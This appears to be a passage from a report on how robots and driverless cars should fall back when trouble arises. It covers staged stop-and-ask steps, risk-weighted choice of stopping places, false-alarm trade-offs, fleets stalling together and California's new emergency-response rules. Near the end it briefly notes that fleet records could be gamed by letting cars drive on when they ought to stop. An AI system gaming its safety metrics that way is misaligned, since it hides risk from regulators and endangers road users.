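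An agent with only one fallback has nothing left to try if that fallback causes a new problem. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* gives a robot four steps: stop, reverse, plan again and ask a human. Stopping protects whoever is in the robot's way. If the stopped robot is blocking a space, reversing and planning again can clear it without using a human's time.

The researchers tested the system on simulated robot-arm tasks, with 600 runs of each version. The "policy" in the table is the learned program that proposes actions.

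| Version | Finished the task | Collided | Got stuck | Needed a human | Used a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | 0% |
| Simple collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 17% | 6% |
| Full safety check | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| Full safety check, plus a model that ranks the safe actions | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 8% |

The full safety check greatly reduced collisions, but the robot got stuck more often. Ranking the safe actions by their expected risk and progress then cut the share of stuck runs to 9%, which was lower than with the policy alone.

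A robot can have a low collision rate and still do its job badly. A version that picked at random among the safe actions collided in 7% of runs, compared with 9% for one that ranked actions without a safety check. But it finished only 31% of its tasks and got stuck in 22%. The researchers want developers to count each of the four steps separately when they report fallbacks, but they report only one overall rate themselves, which combines brief stops with calls for help.

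The test doesn't show how much the four steps contributed, because it didn't include a version that could only stop. It also had no bystanders for the arm to obstruct.

The best order of steps depends on the machine. A robot arm can safely stop first, but a car in traffic should usually try to get out of the way before stopping, and reversing may be dangerous. Each step also needs a time limit, after which the agent moves on to the next. Waymo's cars apparently had no such limit when they waited for replies during the San Francisco blackout.

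### Choosing where to stop

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that a car can't minimise risk by performing a fixed manoeuvre without analysing its surroundings. Even the best stopping place available at the time may be too dangerous to stay in. *Automated vehicles* (2026) argues that a car stopped in a motorway lane should have a strong incentive to rejoin the traffic or limp to the hard shoulder, where stopping usually involves the least risk.

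This second move would mainly help drivers who arrive later. Under the ISO standard, the automated driving system can't return to normal driving by itself after a minimal risk manoeuvre, so someone else may have to approve the move. That person needs to know why the car stopped and who is near it. The Cruise car was also moving out of traffic when it dragged a pedestrian.

To compare stopping places, a planner has to estimate the harm to everyone nearby. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that does this for ordinary driving:

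1. It generates many possible trajectories.
2. For each trajectory, it estimates every road user's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely injury on a scale from 0 to 1. The injury estimate depends on the speeds, masses and angle of impact, and on whether the person is inside a vehicle. It ignores age and gender.
3. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. It uses one that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if nothing better is available.
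4. From the best level available, it picks the trajectory with the lowest cost. The cost normally includes risk, comfort and progress, but if no trajectory is fully valid, only risk counts.

The last rule acts as a fallback, because the car gives up on comfort and progress until it finds a valid trajectory again. The risk part of the cost is

w_B × average risk + w_E × average difference in risk + w_M × (worst possible injury)^γ − w_B × responsibility discount

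The first term favours a low total risk. The second compares every pair of road users and penalises unequal risks. The third depends on the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely, with γ set to at least 1. The discount reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for them, for example because they broke a traffic rule. The weights w_B, w_E and w_M set how much each principle counts.

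In this invented example, a taxi can stop in its lane or pull over. The worst possible injury is the same either way, nobody receives a responsibility discount, and w_B and w_E are both 1.

| | Stop in the lane | Pull over |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the taxi's passengers | 1 | 3 |
| Risk to a cyclist | 0 | 2 |
| Risk to the driver behind | 5 | 2 |
| Average risk | 2 | 2.33 |
| Average difference in risk | 3.33 | 0.67 |
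| Sum of the two averages | 5.33 | 3 |

Stopping in the lane has the lower average risk, but it puts most of that risk on the driver behind. Taking this uneven split into account favours pulling over.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, giving all its principles equal weight. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They then compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. For people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, these risks were much lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. The results for simulated crashes were less clear, with about the same harm to people outside the car under both planners. They attribute this partly to the small number of crashes.

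The other road users in these simulations didn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility discount. For the same reason, the tests can't show how a planner should stop in front of a driver who might brake in response. The discount could also lead the planner to give less weight to harm to that driver, because Geisslinger and colleagues hold the follower responsible for a rear-end collision.

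The planner also counts only collisions with road users it has detected. It leaves out a patient waiting for an ambulance and anyone who arrives after the few seconds the plan covers. For the planner to choose a stopping place well, its designer would have to add the expected harm from obstruction, which depends on the street and how long the car will stay there.

Later research has tried other ways to count risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) defines an egoistic cost, which counts the risk that others pose to the car; an altruistic cost, which counts the risk that the car poses to others; and a collective cost, which is the average of the two. In the taxi example, the lane stop would have lower egoistic and collective costs, while pulling over would have a lower altruistic cost (4 units of risk to others instead of 5).

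*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trained a different planner to account for the risk to others. In one simulated scenario, its car stayed behind a cyclist while traffic filled the opposite lane, whereas a version without the ethical constraints tried to squeeze past. This supports weighing the risk to other people in ordinary driving, but the scenario didn't involve a fallback.

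### Starting while there is still a choice

A car that begins its fallback early has more places to stop. At 15 m/s, each second of warning adds 15 m of road where it could stop. If there is a lay-by every 200 m, the car has a 37.5% chance of reaching one with five seconds of warning and a 75% chance with ten.

Early warnings also produce false alarms. Suppose a fleet has ten real emergencies in a month, and without any warning all ten cars stop in a lane. With ten seconds' warning, only a quarter of the cars that stop do so in a lane. But if the system also stops 40 cars that have nothing wrong with them, an average of 12.5 of the 50 stopped cars block a lane, which is more than the original ten. The system reduces lane stops only if it gives fewer than three false alarms for each real emergency, or fewer than 0.6 if the warning comes five seconds ahead.

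The robot-arm test offers some evidence of this trade-off. The simple check looked for a collision in the next step. The full check also rejected actions that would leave the robot unable to brake in time, so it could intervene earlier. It cut collisions from 11% to 4% but raised fallbacks from 6% of runs to 11%. The full check also included other tests, so earlier intervention may not explain the whole difference.

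A designer can reduce the harm from false alarms by making the fallback's first step easy to reverse. At the first sign of trouble, the car could slow down a little and look for a lay-by, and stop only if the trouble continues. A false alarm would delay the passengers by a few seconds, and the drivers behind would have time to adjust. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* does something similar when it slows gradually before the crest of a hill.

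Starting early also leaves room to steer. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports that evasive steering avoided 81% of collisions and cut the average remaining impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone. These figures don't show how much risk steering moves to people in the next lane, which a designer would need to know before choosing it over braking.

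Extra time helps other people only if the car uses it to find a suitable place to stop. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a review of public incidents, describes several driverless cars in Austin that pulled over during severe weather in 2024. Some still partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

### When many agents fall back at once

Even a small group of stopped vehicles can block a street. Tandon and colleagues describe about ten robotaxis that stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023. They clustered in the traffic lanes of the neighbourhood's narrow streets and couldn't move out of the way.

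The earlier example of a power cut can show what different safeguards would do. In that example, 800 affected cars raise the number of requests to about 188 a minute, but the 70 remote assistants can answer only 70 a minute.

**Local authority to proceed** lets a car decide for itself in circumstances the company has specified beforehand. If this removed four out of five requests from the affected cars, the total would fall to 60 a minute and the assistants could keep up. The assistants and the people stuck behind the cars would benefit, but people crossing the junctions might face more risk. After the blackout, Waymo adopted a version of this that lets it tell its cars about a regional outage.

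**Reserved staff** answer only the most urgent calls. Ambulance crews and dispatchers would get through sooner if the company kept ten of its 70 assistants free for the emergency services. The other 60 would take about 25 minutes instead of 19 to answer all 800 cars once, so people behind ordinary stalled cars would wait longer. The company could reduce the harm from these longer waits by answering cars that block junctions before those stopped at the kerb.

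**Staggered requests** help only if the cars can wait somewhere harmless. Suppose 800 cars briefly lose their data connection and each need one answer from staff. The staff can give about 28 answers a minute on top of their ordinary work, so reaching every car takes nearly half an hour, whatever the order. A car given a 20-minute wait could spend it parked instead of in a junction. During a long power cut, staggering does little because new requests keep arriving faster than the staff can answer them.

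Tandon and colleagues also recommend teaching cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police officers and firefighters. A person at the scene could then clear a street without waiting for the company. This would help most when the company's staff are overloaded, but the car would have to recognise who had the authority to direct it.

### Rules that give other people a claim

These safeguards cost the company money, while much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted regulations that gave the emergency services a stronger claim on companies. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

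California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the official text for test permits. For driverless vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), a manufacturer must certify that:

- remote staff who understand the vehicle's situation will pick up calls on a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds
- an official near the vehicle can reach these staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device
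- the staff can immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs
- the company will direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message, which identifies the area electronically.

The California DMV's announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the 30-second and two-minute limits as duties of autonomous-vehicle companies generally. It also says the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather when public safety requires it. A limit on fleet size would reduce the number of cars that could stall together.

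San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo during the blackout and spent most of those 156 minutes of calls on hold. If staff had met the 30-second rule on every call, the dispatchers would have waited at most 15.5 minutes in total.

However, neither time limit covers how long a company takes to clear the road. A company can answer a call in ten seconds and still take 40 minutes to retrieve the car. It has two minutes to tell its cars to leave an area, but a car that has broken down or lost its connection may be unable to do so. Geofencing also requires an official to notice the problem and send a message during an emergency, and it may push the cars into neighbouring streets.

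The geofencing duty comes from a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department revised its definition of an area to avoid after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, federal law might override the state's voice device requirement because NHTSA regulates vehicle design.

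Police can now issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car commits a moving violation. Phil Koopman, a driverless-car safety researcher, told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, though he saw some merit in the argument that keeping count of violations could be enough to motivate one.

New Texas regulations will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of driverless fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, links the change to robotaxis that blocked emergency responders. It is unclear from the summary whether Texas sets time limits like California's.

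It is too early to tell whether these rules reduce delays. NHTSA's letter about blocked emergency crews is dated 8 July 2026, a week after California's emergency provisions took effect, so it isn't evidence for or against them. A fair test would compare how long cars blocked emergency crews before and after the change, adjusting for the size of the fleet.

### What a report of each fallback should contain

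That comparison would need a record of every fallback, including those that ended without a crash. The table lists the proposed contents of each record beside existing rules and those regulators have drafted.

| Item | Why it matters | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Distinguishes a timeout from a fault or a late reply | California asks applicants for driverless test permits to explain the causes of system failures |
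| Place | A stop just beyond a bend is more dangerous than one at the kerb | California's immobilisation reports concern stops in active traffic lanes; the UN draft required no report of an unsafe stopping place |
| Duration | A three-minute stop and a 40-minute stop cause different delays | California separately counts stops of at least two minutes, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its reports |
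| People delayed | Shows who bore the cost | The UN draft's thresholds concern injury and damage instead of delay |
| Time to clearance | Shows how quickly the company fixed the problem | California's 30-second and two-minute limits cover only the company's first response |
| Braking rate | Shows the risk to the driver behind | California requires reports of hard braking |
| Distance driven | Allows fair comparisons between fleets | California requires it |

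The record should count time to clearance from the moment the car begins to obstruct others, because a delay in noticing the problem adds to the harm. It should list delayed emergency vehicles separately, because adding up the minutes lost would make a delayed bus seem much more important than a delayed ambulance. If 50 bus passengers each lose 41 minutes, the total is 2,050 minutes, while a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late loses only 40. A company could estimate how many people were delayed from its cars' cameras and report the number in broad bands.

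The DMV's definition of a "vehicle immobilization" leaves out many harmful stops. It covers a driverless car that stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue until somebody retrieves it or a human drives it, on site or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for half an hour and then moves after advice from a remote assistant doesn't qualify. At most about 4% of Waymo's long stops during the San Francisco blackout would have met the definition, because the cars drove on by themselves after the rest.

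The DMV uses these records when deciding whether a company may expand. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies applying to deploy Level 4 or 5 vehicles to report their immobilisations and hard braking over the previous 12 months. A wider definition would give the department a better idea of the burden on other road users before it allows a larger fleet.

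Regulators shouldn't judge companies on fallback counts alone, because a company could then improve its record by letting its cars drive on when they should stop.

Much the same record would work outside driving. A lender could record why its model deferred each application, how long the applicant waited and what the final decision was. This would also show whether any fairness remedy had helped. For a software agent, the stopping place would be the last step it completed, and time to clearance would be how long the user waited for someone to finish or reverse the task.
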